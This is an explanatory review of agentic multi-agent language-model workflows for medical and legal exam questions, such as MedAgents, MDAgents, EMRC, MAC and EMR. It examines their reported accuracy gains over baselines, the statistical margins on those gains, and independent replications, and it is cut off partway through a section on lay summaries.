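# Agentic language-model workflows in medicine and law: reported gains over simple baselines and how far they generalise

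## What is an agentic workflow, and what counts as a simple baseline?

An agentic workflow is a designed sequence of calls to a language model, with added roles, tools or checks, that produces one result. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to a user's text (the prompt). Since 2023, researchers have built such workflows for medical and legal tasks. Some have the model play a panel of specialists discussing a patient, and others have it play lawyers arguing before a judge. Many reportedly score higher than the model does when a user simply asks it the question. The simpler method in such a comparison is called the baseline. Much of the disagreement about these systems concerns baselines.

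### Models, agents and workflows

The base model is the language model that a workflow calls. An agent is a language model with a role or a goal, which acts in steps and may use tools such as web search or a code interpreter. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, represent an agent as a base model, a system prompt (the standing instructions that set its role) and a set of tools. They represent a workflow as a graph whose nodes are agents and whose edges determine which agent runs next and what it receives. If two or more agents exchange messages, or a program combines their outputs, the workflow is a multi-agent system. A model that reviews and revises its own answer within one loop is still a single agent under the definition that Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) use in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*.

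The terms "workflow" and "agent" are used in different ways. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves "workflow" for systems that follow paths fixed in code and "agent" for those in which the model chooses its next step. By that stricter usage, a panel with a preprogrammed order of discussion is a workflow, whatever its members are called.

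*MedAgents* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) is an early medical example. One of its illustrations is a multiple-choice exam question about the cause of symptoms in a three-month-old who has a heart murmur and coughs and struggles to breathe while feeding. The model first lists the medical fields relevant to the question, usually five, and to the four answer options, usually two. It then writes an analysis from each field's standpoint, and another call to the model condenses the analyses into a report. The model is then prompted as each specialist in turn to approve the report or propose a change, and another call revises the report to include any changes. Voting repeats until every specialist approves, for at most five rounds, and a final call picks an answer based on the report. Even when the first draft is approved, one question takes well over a dozen calls.

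In law, *L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2025) describes a workflow that uses a search loop instead of a panel. Suppose a user asks whether a tax credit still applies this year. A query agent turns the question into a structured search with a jurisdiction and a date range, and a search agent runs it against the web, a local document store or a database of US court opinions. A judge agent then uses a checklist to assess whether the sources support the facts, fit the jurisdiction, cover the right dates and agree with one another. It either accepts the evidence or returns notes for another search. Finally, a summary agent writes the answer and attaches a source to each claim. Other legal workflows add planning and memory. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of due diligence, where a planning step breaks the work into smaller jobs and a memory module keeps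 the context of the matter from one job to the next.

The cardiologist and the radiologist on a MedAgents panel are the same model with different instructions. According to Xu and colleagues, most current multi-agent systems work this way. They argue that a single model can reproduce such a system in one continuous conversation if, at each step, it receives the role instructions and visible history that the separate agent would have received. The same model given the same input has the same probability of producing each possible output, so the history at the next step has the same distribution, and by induction so does the whole transcript. The argument assumes that tools return the same result for the same input, that routing depends only on the visible history, and that the model's output is either deterministic or generated with shared randomness.

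So assigning a role does not give the base model medical or legal knowledge it lacks. Role prompts may still draw out knowledge that the model would not use when asked a plain question, and the extra calls give it more attempts. New information has to come from tools, retrieved documents or a second base model. Some workflows mix base models, and the simulation argument does not cover them.

### The tests

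Three sets of questions recur in this literature. MedQA was assembled from medical board exams by Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*. Its English test set has 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. Each PubMedQA question is answered yes, no or maybe from the abstract of a biomedical paper, and the usual test set has 500 questions. Bar Exam QA, from *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025), has four-option questions from the multistate bar exam that US law graduates take, each paired with a passage that supports the answer.

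Multiple-choice accuracy is easy to compute and compare, but it measures only whether a model picks the correct option. The options also give the model a lot of help, which it would not get with a real patient. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave twelve models the same medical questions with and without the answer choices, and mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the choices were removed. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because a question worded "which of the following" can have several defensible answers without the choices. Even so, all twelve models lost more than 20 points.

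Exam questions also leave out difficulties found in practice. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, note that MedQA assumes the supplied facts are enough for an answer, whereas a real record may leave the decision open. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) says that such tests often capture a single point in time and miss the repeated steps of clinical work. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in their bar questions, whose fact patterns are short, stylised and fictional. Answer accuracy also misses citation errors in law, where a system can choose the right letter but cite a source that does not exist or does not support the claim. Yuan and Wang therefore audit citations separately.

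These questions are public, and the historical part of Bar Exam QA is also in the training set of another popular benchmark, so models may well have trained on it. When Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer choices, the strongest model could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions. Accuracy was on average 7.4 points higher on questions a model could reconstruct, though most correct answers came from questions it could not. Memorization probably inflates the scores somewhat but doesn't account for most of the correct answers.

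### The baselines

The usual baselines are, roughly from weakest to strongest, zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting, chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency. Zero-shot prompting asks the model once, with no worked examples. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved questions before the new one. Chain-of-thought prompting makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes just by adding the line "Let's think step by step". Self-consistency samples several answers from one model and takes the most common; Tang and colleagues sampled five. It uses several calls per question, as a workflow does, so it is a fairer comparison than a single call.

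Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents first and gives them to the model with the question. It is the obvious baseline for a legal workflow that searches the web, because with a zero-shot baseline, gains from the search would count as gains from the agents.

A reasoning model, used alone, is a more recent competitor. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, define it as a model whose training has optimised it to reason through several steps internally, with no outside program to divide up the work. On their 862 deliberately hard medical questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 27.8% by itself. The older GPT-4o scored between 25% and 30% inside various agent workflows, at ten or more times the cost per question. (Agents on top of o3-mini raised its score further, so a strong baseline does not settle the matter against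 workflows.)

The last baseline is a conventional model trained on labelled examples for a single task. How it ranks against the other baselines depends heavily on the task. In 2020, the best system Jin and colleagues tested on the English MedQA questions scored 36.7%. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, the best fine-tuned model of 2022 scored 50.3% on MedQA, while the best general model they ran in September 2026 scored 94.7%. The scores on PubMedQA were much closer, at 78.2% and 81.6%. A small trained model can be hard to beat when the task is to sort inputs into a few categories and labelled examples exist.

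A more elaborate prompt is not always a stronger baseline. With GPT-4 as the base model, Tang and colleagues found that zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting scored 61.8% on MedQA, against 73.0% for plain zero-shot prompting. Their own workflow scored 83.7% with the same model. Its lead depended on the baseline: 21.9 percentage points over zero-shot chain-of-thought, 10.7 over plain zero-shot prompting, and 0.8 over few-shot chain-of-thought with self-consistency. They stress the zero-shot comparisons because their workflow uses no worked examples, which is reasonable if examples are hard to get. The few-shot comparison would matter more to a hospital that wants the best available answer.

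Two baselines with the same name can differ as well. Yuan and Wang measured zero-shot GPT-4o-mini at 55.2% on Bar Exam QA, while Zheng and colleagues had earlier reported 49.7%. That 5.5-point difference is much larger than the 0.7 points that the better version of the L-MARS workflow added. The prompts may have differed, and perhaps the questions did too, since Yuan and Wang used 594 historical questions and the original paper lists 1,195. Comparing the new workflow with the old baseline would have shown a gain of about six points, nearly all of it due to the difference between the baselines.

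The baseline also changes over time. In October 2026, Freyer and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on all 1,273 MedQA test questions, using a low reasoning setting, one call per question and no tools. It answered 96.86% correctly, so a workflow built on that model could answer at most 40 more questions correctly. Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest solution and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves outcomes. It considers a single call with retrieval and examples enough for many applications.

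### The size of a gain and its margin of error

Papers report gains either in percentage points or as relative changes, and the two are easy to confuse. If a baseline answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and a workflow answers 50, the gain is 10 percentage points, but the relative change is 25%, because 10 is a quarter of 40. If the scores were 80 and 90, the gain would still be 10 points, but the relative change would be only 12.5%, and the number of mistakes would have halved. Readers need to know the baseline to convert between these measures. For example, Kim and colleagues report relative changes from multi-agent structure that range from +80.8% to −70.0%. A rise of 80.8% would be about 16 points from a baseline of 20% and about 40 points from a baseline of 50%.

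Chance matters too, since a different draw of questions would have produced a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error on either side. At 85% accuracy the margin is about 10 points with 50 questions, 5 points with 200 and 4 points with 300. The full MedQA test brings it down to 2. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many questions, and many medical and legal workflows have faced only a few hundred. MedAgents' scores on MedQA come from a random sample of 300, so its 0.8-point lead over the strongest baseline could easily be luck. The 10.7-point lead over zero-shot prompting is much harder to explain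 that way.

For very small tests, the formula understates the uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated data and found that with 100 questions its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a system answers all of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is absurd. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval.

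The margins above apply to a single score. The margin for the difference between two scores from separate sets of questions is about 1.4 times as large. When both systems answer the same questions, a paired comparison can give a smaller margin because it counts only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong. For example, Freyer and colleagues tested two models on the same 1,273 questions, of which one model alone got 60 right and the other alone got 70 right. The difference is 0.8 points, with a margin of about 1.7 points if paired and about 2.5 if unpaired. The difference is smaller than either margin, so the two models are statistically indistinguishable.

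Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares a very large number of model pairs and gives the rule of thumb that, on many tests, the standard error of a paired difference is close to that of a single model's accuracy. On 300 questions at 85% accuracy, a gain of less than about 4 points may therefore be noise. Averaging several runs per question can make the comparison more precise. In Wang's example of a 164-question coding test, the smallest detectable difference falls from 11 points unpaired to 8 paired, and to between 2 and 4 when runs are also averaged. Repeated runs can't replace more questions, because the spread between runs on a fixed set reflects only the randomness in the model's answers and not the chance in which questions were drawn.

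### Three claims behind one number

Readers may take a reported gain to support three separate claims. The narrowest is that the system scored higher than its baseline on this test, which a paired comparison on enough questions can establish.

A stronger claim is that the gain came from the system's structure, such as its roles, discussion or checking loop, and not from better prompts, an added search tool or more computation. Kim and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for comparing systems that differed in prompts, tools or computing budget as well as in structure. Even a large, statistically significant gain in such a comparison doesn't show what caused it. To isolate the effect of structure, researchers have to give the baseline the same base model and tools and a matched computing budget.

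The broadest claim is that the reported gain will also appear with a newer base model, on another exam, under another country's law or in a working clinic. Only tests in those settings can provide evidence for or against this claim, preferably without retuning the workflow for each one.

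## How do teams of medical agents answer exam questions, and what gains did their authors report?

Most medical multi-agent systems imitate a hospital case conference, where specialists from several departments discuss one patient. Since 2023, their designers have changed how the panel of agents forms, which models it uses and what it keeps from earlier cases. Nearly all report exam scores about 1 to 13 percentage points higher than those of a single model working alone.

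### One question through a panel

Tang and colleagues published several discussions from their MedAgents system. One is about a 23-year-old student who has monthly attacks of chest discomfort, breathlessness, shaking and sweating, and avoids leaving home for fear of an attack in public. The task is to choose the best of five drugs for long-term treatment. The correct answer is citalopram, an antidepressant that doctors also use to treat panic attacks.

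The model first named five relevant fields: cardiology, psychiatry, pulmonology, endocrinology and neurology. It then wrote an analysis as a specialist in each. The cardiology and neurology analyses recommended citalopram, the endocrinology one discussed citalopram's effect on hormones, and the pulmonology one leaned towards propranolol, a drug that slows the heart. The psychiatry analysis should have been the most useful, but it digressed to quetiapine, an antipsychotic. The next call merged the analyses into a report that recommended citalopram together with propranolol, a combination that was not among the options. In the vote, the simulated cardiologist and neurologist rejected the report and the other three specialists approved it. Two objections were enough to trigger a revision. The revised report recommended citalopram alone, and the final call chose that answer.

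Discussion did correct a mistake in this case, as Tang and colleagues say, but the merging step had introduced that mistake. Citalopram was already the most common suggestion in the first five analyses, so a simple vote among them would probably have given the same answer with far fewer model calls.

They argue that a panel helps because specialist roles draw out medical knowledge that a plain prompt leaves unused, and several rounds of review catch errors. They also think a panel is safer than chain-of-thought prompting, which often lowered scores in their tests. In one example, the model correctly named the femur as the large bone above the kneecap when asked directly, but answered the tibia when told to reason step by step.

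However, assigning roles to a model can't supply knowledge it lacks, and the MedAgents paper's own error analysis suggests that knowledge was the main problem. In a sample of 40 questions that the system got wrong, the paper attributed 77% of the errors to medical knowledge that the model lacked or misapplied, and only 8% to faulty step-by-step reasoning.

### How the choice of baseline changes the gain

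The MedAgents results are dated because the base models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are several generations old. The test covered nine question sets: MedQA, PubMedQA, MedMCQA (from Indian medical entrance exams) and six medical subjects from MMLU, a broad academic exam. The average gain across all nine depends on the baseline, as does the gain on MedQA alone.

With GPT-4, MedAgents averaged 86.7%, but the size of its gain depends on the baseline. The gain was 6.1 points over plain zero-shot prompting (80.6%) and 3.7 points over zero-shot chain-of-thought with self-consistency (83.0%). Adding worked examples to the self-consistency baseline raised its average to 85.4% and reduced the gain to 1.3 points. The gain was 13.4 points over few-shot chain-of-thought without self-consistency (73.3%). With GPT-3.5, MedAgents led the strongest baseline by just half a point.

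Tang and colleagues sampled 300 questions per dataset, but the six MMLU subjects have only 1,089 questions in total, so most must have supplied fewer than 300. If the test included every MMLU question, the 95% margin of error on the nine-dataset average is about 1.5 points. The 3.7-point gain over zero-shot self-consistency is therefore probably real, but the 1.3-point gain could be due to chance.

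### Which steps helped

Tang and colleagues added the steps one at a time on MedQA to find out which ones mattered. Direct prompting scored 49%, and chain-of-thought scored 55%. Adding specialist analyses raised the score to 62%, adding the merged report raised it to 65%, and adding rounds of voting and revision raised it to 67%. The specialist analyses therefore accounted for 7 of the 12 points gained over chain-of-thought, and the voting and revision for 2.

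These figures are rough. The authors don't name the base model, and the scores match neither GPT-3.5's nor GPT-4's in the main results. All five scores are whole numbers, which would fit a sample of 100 questions. The margin of error would then be about 9 points, and even with 300 questions it would be more than 5. The test provides some evidence that the analyses raise scores, but almost none that the discussion does.

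A better test of the roles compared a panel of six different specialists with a panel of six specialists in the same field, using GPT-3.5 and 300 questions. The mixed panel scored 64.1% on MedQA and the uniform panel 59.2%. On MedMCQA the difference was much smaller, 59.3% against 58.1%. Variety seems to help a panel, at least on MedQA. But self-consistency with the same model, using five samples and no roles, scored 61.3% on MedQA, which is above the uniform panel and only 2.8 points below the mixed one.

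Tang and colleagues also removed individual specialists from the panel. Accuracy on MedQA fell from 63.8% to 60.5% without the most relevant specialist but rose to 66.2% without the least relevant one. The pattern was the same on MedMCQA. Because people had to judge relevance by hand, the test used only 20 questions. Its margin of error is about 21 points, too large to show whether an irrelevant specialist does more harm than good.

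### Matching the team to the question

If adding another specialist can make an answer worse, easy questions may be better answered without a panel. *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a triage step, in which a moderator first rates each question as low, moderate or high in complexity. The moderator is the base model in the role of a general practitioner.

A question with a low rating goes to a single simulated doctor, who answers it using three worked examples. A moderate rating brings in a team, in which each member can send an opinion to a colleague of its choice. The program then compares the members' answers, and if they disagree, the moderator gives each member feedback before another round. A question with a high rating goes through a chain of teams. An initial assessment team writes a report, diagnostic teams add theirs, and a final review team completes the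 file. A last model call then picks the answer from that file. On average, the single doctor took about 15 seconds per question, the team 96 and the chain 226.

The reasoning behind this comes from clinical practice, where a family doctor handles routine complaints and refers difficult ones. Kim and colleagues argue that a full team is excessive for an easy question and may make the answer too pessimistic, and that a lone generalist may not deal adequately with a hard one. So the benefit depends on whether the model can tell the two apart. They tested this on 25 MedQA questions, answering each one ten times by each route. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are a question's success rates by its best, middle and worst route, the expected accuracy of the whole system on that question is

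a·p₁ + b·p₂ + c·p₃

where a, b and c are the probabilities that the moderator picks each route. Their estimates were 0.81, 0.11 and 0.08, so the moderator usually chose well, though the estimate for a had a spread of 0.29.

They also tested each route separately by sending every question through it. On text-only questions, the single doctor scored 64.2%, the team 71.6% and the chain of teams 65.8%. Triage, which chose a route for each question, scored 81.2%. The chain of teams was the most elaborate route but barely beat one doctor, so the gain came from choosing among routes rather than from adding agents. Another test, on complex questions with images, measured the effects of discussion and order of work separately. Letting agents discuss the case added 6 points when they worked one after another and 3 when they worked in parallel. Switching from sequential to parallel work added at least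 14 points.

MDAgents came first on seven of ten benchmarks, most of which were run with GPT-4 as the base model. On MedQA, it scored 88.7%, compared with 83.9% for the baseline, few-shot chain-of-thought with self-consistency. MedAgents scored below that baseline, at 79.1%.

However, each benchmark had only 50 test questions, so a score of 88.7% has a standard error of √(0.887 × 0.113 / 50), or 4.5 points, and a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. The 4.8-point lead amounts to two or three questions. Kim and colleagues ran each test with three random seeds, and the ± figures beside their scores show the spread between those runs. If each seed also drew fresh questions, the sample was effectively 150 and the margin about 5 points, still slightly more than the lead.

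The results across all ten benchmarks are more convincing. MDAgents averaged about 72%, against 65% for a majority vote among agents, the best baseline by that measure, and 63% for self-consistency. A gap of 7 points over 500 questions is unlikely to be luck, but some of the baselines look weak. On DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patient records, self-consistency scored 52.1%, while plain zero-shot prompting scored 70.3%. The lead also depended on the base model. With Gemini-Pro, MDAgents scored 65.0% on SymCat, another set of synthetic records, while a single-agent prompting method called Medprompt scored 92.5%.

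The best evidence for MDAgents is in an appendix, where Kim and colleagues report results on the whole MedQA test set using the smaller GPT-4o mini. MDAgents scored 83.6%, self-consistency 77.2% and plain zero-shot prompting 71.5%. On a test of that size, the 6.4-point gain over self-consistency is much larger than chance would be likely to produce.

Kim and colleagues also report in their abstract that two additions to the system, a review by the moderator and a tool that retrieves medical texts, improved average accuracy by 11.8%. This is a relative increase, from 71.8% to 80.3%, or 8.5 percentage points. Retrieval alone added 3.4 points and the review alone 5.8. The combined gain is slightly less than the sum of the separate gains (9.2 points), although Kim and colleagues call the combination synergistic.

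Teams of agents cost more to run than a single model call. Running MDAgents with GPT-4 on the full MedQA test would cost an estimated $172, against $55 for chain-of-thought prompting. But MDAgents can use fewer calls than a system that convenes a panel for every question. With three agents it averaged 9.3 calls per question, while MedAgents needed 20.3 with five agents. Self-consistency needed 6.0.

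### Teams of different models

Some newer systems still use role play and change only the rules of discussion. *MediHive* (Wang and Yang, 2026) removes the coordinator, so agents choose their own roles. They debate only if too few of them agree at the start. Wang and Yang report scores of 84.3% on MedQA and 78.4% on PubMedQA.

Other researchers combine different base models to widen the panel's knowledge. Bao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise-aware Multi-LLM Recruitment and Collaboration for Medical Decision-Making*, found that models with similar overall scores differed considerably in how well they did on individual medical subjects. Their system, EMRC, is designed to send each question to the models best at that kind of question.

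To do so, they first had 13 open models, with 8 to 34 billion parameters each, answer the 1,272 questions in MedQA's validation set. A much larger model sorted those questions into nine hospital departments and three levels of difficulty. The result is a table of each model's accuracy by department and difficulty. When a new question arrives, a classifier assigns it a department and a level, and each model gets the score

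0.7 × (accuracy in that department) + 0.3 × (accuracy at that level).

The four highest-scoring models answer the question and rate their own confidence. The top scorer then acts as judge and lists errors in all four answers. All four models answer again, given these comments, and a final model combines the results.

Bao and colleagues give the example of a woman with chronic widespread pain, which the models diagnosed as fibromyalgia. Two of the four models first chose gabapentin. The judge's feedback was that guidelines put antidepressants such as paroxetine first, and in the second round all four models chose paroxetine, the correct option. The explanation was still unreliable, because the judge's next feedback contradicted its first by criticising the models for claiming that this class of antidepressant is a first-choice treatment.

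EMRC scored 83.4% on the full MedQA test, 4.2 points above the best single model's 79.2%. Chance would not readily explain a gain of that size. On NEJMQA, 655 questions from Israel's 2022 specialist licensing exam, EMRC scored 71.9%, compared with 66.4% for GPT-4 and 64.4% for the best model in its own pool.

Part of this gain comes from choosing the right model for each question rather than from teamwork. With only one model per question, EMRC scored 67.6% on NEJMQA, about 3 points more than the best single model in the pool scored when it answered every question. Using four models per question added another 4.3 points, and adding a fifth made the result slightly worse. Choosing the four best models overall, regardless of subject, gave 67.9%. The table of each model's strengths therefore seems to help, even though its data came from a different exam.

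*MAC* (Peng, Bao and Yuan, 2025) handles disagreement in almost the opposite way. It starts with six open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, chosen for size, speed and varied output rather than accuracy. After each round, a program compares the models' texts character by character and drops the two models whose texts match the rest least. The remaining models read the surviving answers and write new ones. The rationale is that an outlier is more likely to be a confident mistake than a correct answer the others missed, and that keeping it would mislead them.

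On NEJMQA, MAC averaged 69.9% over three runs, 4.6 points more than its best member. On MedQA it scored 79.9%, only 1.2 points more than its best member, which is within the margin of error. A version built from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92.6% on MedQA, against 91.0% for GPT-5.1 alone. This gain was small because the stronger models left less room for improvement. The 16.55% advantage on NEJMQA reported in the abstract is over another multi-agent system, which scored below several single models in the paper's results. On a third test, a health exam, every figure reported for MAC is identical to GPT-5.1's, apparently because of a copying error, so those scores aren't reliable evidence.

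To justify removing outliers, Peng and colleagues counted answers on NEJMQA. The majority was right on 525 of the 655 questions, and a minority was right when the majority was wrong on only five. By that count, a plain majority vote would have scored 80.2%. MAC scored 69.9% with the open models and 80.7% with the closed ones. The authors don't specify which set of models they counted, and their baselines don't include a majority vote. Such a vote might have beaten MAC with the open models and would have roughly matched it with the closed ones.

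### Learning from solved questions

The panels described so far do not learn from earlier questions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EMR*, argue that this makes them repeat mistakes, whereas doctors learn from past cases. Their system has a planner that chooses departments, an agent for each department, a summary agent that decides on the answer, and a library of lessons written in ordinary language.

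The system builds the library by practising on questions with known answers, without changing the base model's weights. After each attempt, another model call compares the panel's reasoning with the correct answer and records a lesson, either a strategy that worked or a warning about what went wrong. Lessons range from general principles through common patterns to single cases. The model merges or drops new lessons that closely resemble old ones. For each test question, the system fetches three lessons and gives them to every agent.

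EMR averaged 81.1% on nine tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that averaged 68.6% alone. With GPT-4o, EMR averaged 93.9%, compared with 85.0% for the model alone. On MedQA, EMR with GPT-4o reached 96.8%, about what Freyer and colleagues measured for GPT-6.1 Sol with a single call. A good workflow can evidently raise an old model to the level of a much newer one on this exam, at least if the workflow can practise on questions with known answers.

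The practice questions complicate the comparison. Shi and colleagues used half of MedQA, with its answers, to build the library and tested on the other half. The single model in the comparison received no examples at all, and neither it nor any other baseline used self-consistency. Their ablation with Qwen3-8B on MedQA helps to separate the parts:

| Version of EMR | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single model | 70.2% |
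| Team without library | 74.3% |
| Library without planner and departments | 78.1% |
| Team with library | 81.0% |

The library alone added 7.9 points to the single model's score, and the team alone added 4.1. Some of the library's contents were specific to the exam. When Shi and colleagues built it from MedMCQA questions instead, it added 3.2 points to the team's MedQA score, about half of the 6.7 points it added when built from MedQA questions. They also found cases in which agents reinforced one another's false assumption instead of checking it.

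### The reported gains side by side

The table gives the main results in percentage points, with gains calculated before rounding. "Best member" means the most accurate single model on the team or in its pool.

| System | Reported by | Base model | Test | Score | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgents, 2023 | Tang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Nine datasets, up to 300 questions each | 86.7% | Plain zero-shot, 80.6% | 6.1 |
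| | | | | | Zero-shot self-consistency, 83.0% | 3.7 |
| | | | | | Few-shot self-consistency, 85.4% | 1.3 |
| MDAgents, 2024 | Kim and colleagues | GPT-4 | MedQA, 50 questions, three seeds | 88.7% | Few-shot self-consistency, 83.9% | 4.8 |
| | | GPT-4o mini | MedQA, full test set | 83.6% | Few-shot self-consistency, 77.2% | 6.4 |
| EMRC, 2025 | Bao and colleagues | Four of 13 open models | MedQA, 1,273 questions | 83.4% | Best member, 79.2% | 4.2 |
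| | | | NEJMQA, 655 questions | 71.9% | Best member, 64.4% | 7.5 |
| MAC, 2025 | Peng and colleagues | Six open models | MedQA, 1,273 questions | 79.9% | Best member, 78.8% | 1.2 |
| | | | NEJMQA, 655 questions | 69.9% | Best member, 65.2% | 4.6 |
| | | Three closed models | MedQA, 1,273 questions | 92.6% | Best member, 91.0% | 1.6 |
| EMR, 2026 | Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Nine tests, half of MedQA among them | 81.1% | Single model, zero-shot, 68.6% | 12.5 |
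| | | GPT-4o | The same nine tests | 93.9% | Single model, zero-shot, 85.0% | 8.9 |

The system that practised on solved questions had the two largest gains, but it was compared with the weakest kind of baseline, a single zero-shot call. Gains over self-consistency or the best member of the team range from 1.2 to 7.5 points. Several gains are too large to be chance, so the authors' narrowest claim, that their systems beat the chosen baselines on these exams, often holds. But the tests of EMRC, MAC and EMR don't include a plain majority vote over repeated answers, the most obvious baseline for a system that calls models many times.

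## Do the medical gains survive independent comparison?

Most of the gains in the previous section come from experiments in which a system's designers also ran the baselines. Other researchers have since run MedAgents, MDAgents and similar systems with different base models, and the gains have often shrunk or disappeared. MDAgents, for example, went from about 5 points ahead of self-consistency to 11 points behind it.

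Most of this evidence comes from three studies, none by the team that built MDAgents. They aren't fully independent, though, since two have the same lead author and MedAgents' designers took part in the third.

### The same exam with another base model

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared single models, multi-agent systems and conventional trained models on four kinds of medical work: answering questions, writing summaries for lay readers, predicting outcomes from patient records, and analysing clinical data. The question-answering tests were run in April 2025, mostly with DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China. Besides MedAgents and MDAgents, they included ColaCare, in which doctor agents review a combined report, and ReConcile, in which agents built on different base models discuss a question and then take a vote weighted by their confidence.

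The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, 200 per test. PathVQA has yes-or-no questions about pathology images, and the VQA-RAD questions here are also yes-or-no but are about radiology scans. Self-consistency here means taking a vote over chain-of-thought answers.

| Method | MedQA | PubMedQA | PathVQA | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best conventional trained model | 36.6% | 70.4% | 91.4% | 89.1% |
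| Zero-shot | 77.5% | 80.6% | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Chain-of-thought | 87.3% | 83.3% | 73.4% | 69.0% |
| Self-consistency | 89.9% | 83.4% | 74.5% | 69.6% |
| MedAgents | 85.3% | 83.9% | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| ColaCare | 84.7% | 83.5% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| MDAgents | 78.8% | 77.2% | 72.3% | 67.9% |
| ReConcile | 78.0% | 77.9% | 49.0% | 70.5% |

MedAgents again beat zero-shot prompting on MedQA, by 7.8 points, compared with the 10.7 points originally reported with GPT-4. The zero-shot prompt in this test asked for only the letter of the answer. A single call with a prompt that asked for reasoning first scored 9.8 points higher than the letter-only prompt, which put it ahead of MedAgents. MedAgents' simulated specialists also write out their reasoning, and this may account for much of its lead over zero-shot prompting, rather than the specialists' roles or voting.

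Chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4's score in the MedAgents experiments but was a strong baseline with DeepSeek-V3. Without reasoning, a majority vote over several letter-only answers scored 77.7%, only 0.2 points more than a single such answer.

Self-consistency beat MedAgents by 4.7 points on 200 MedQA questions, but that lead could be due to chance, since even a paired comparison would have a margin of error of about 4 or 5 points. The published scores are also averages over ten random resamples of the same answers, which adds a little noise, probably under a point. So the MedQA result doesn't establish that a MedAgents panel does worse than a simple vote, but it gives a user of DeepSeek-V3 no reason to use the panel. On PubMedQA, the two methods were half a point apart.

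### Why did MDAgents' result reverse?

MDAgents is a harder case, because Kim and colleagues had reported a lead over self-consistency on MedQA twice.

| | Kim and colleagues, main test | Kim and colleagues, full test | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Questions | 50, three seeds | Whole test set | 200 |
| Worked examples in the baseline | Yes | Yes | No |
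| MDAgents code | Designers' own | Designers' own | Adapted from the public code |
| Self-consistency | 83.9% | 77.2% | 89.9% |
| MDAgents | 88.7% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Difference | +4.8 | +6.4 | −11.1 |

Small samples can't explain the reversal. The 11.1-point deficit is larger than the margin of error on 200 questions, which is about 7 points even if the comparison is unpaired, and the 6.4-point lead comes from more than a thousand questions. Both results are probably real for the conditions tested.

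The base models also differed. DeepSeek-V3 is much stronger than GPT-4o mini on this exam, scoring 87.3% with single-call chain-of-thought against 76.6%. A better base model should have raised MDAgents' score, but MDAgents scored 4.8 points lower with DeepSeek-V3. This suggests that something in the workflow went wrong with the new model, or that the adapted code behaved differently from the original.

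The triage step is one possible cause. MDAgents sends a question it rates as easy to a single simulated doctor, so a model that rates most exam questions as easy would rarely use a team. MDAgents' 78.8% is close to what DeepSeek-V3 scored when it answered directly, with or without worked examples (76.9% and 77.5%). This is consistent with teams rarely being used, but the scores alone can't confirm it. Running the original code and the adapted code on the same questions with both base models would test this directly.

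The reversal undermines the claim that MDAgents is a generally better way to answer exam questions, because a user who connects it to another good model may get a worse result than from a simple vote. The original measurements could still be correct.

### Images and open-ended answers

The agents did better on radiology images. MedAgents scored 77.1% on the yes-or-no VQA-RAD questions, 7.5 points above self-consistency, and ColaCare beat self-consistency by 4.5 points. On pathology images, MedAgents led by only 1.4 points, and ReConcile scored 49.0%, about what guessing would give.

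Even the radiology gain is uncertain. With 200 questions, it is near the limit of what chance could produce, and it disappeared when Zhu and colleagues used 179 open-ended questions from the same collection. On those, zero-shot prompting scored 46.4%, MDAgents 45.7% and MedAgents 43.0%. Conventional models trained on medical images and questions scored much higher, with 89.1% on the yes-or-no questions and 72.0% on the open-ended ones. A hospital with labelled images for a narrow task would have got much better results by training a model on them than by combining several general-purpose models.

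On the free-form version of PubMedQA, zero-shot answers scored 91.2%, while MedAgents scored 81.6% and MDAgents 62.5%. Some of the agents' deficit may reflect the style of their answers rather than their medical content. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with the conclusion of the original paper. It was instructed to penalise excessive length and unhelpful details missing from the reference, and the zero-shot model was instructed to answer concisely. Chain-of-thought answers also scored nearly 8 points lower than zero-shot answers.

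### Lay summaries

The second kind of task, rewriting medical research for people without medical training, has a similar grading problem. The multi-agent system was adapted from AgentSimp, a text-simplification workflow. Seven agents worked in sequence. One set guidelines, others extracted the main points, drafted and checked the text, added metaphors and explained terms, and the last proofread the result.

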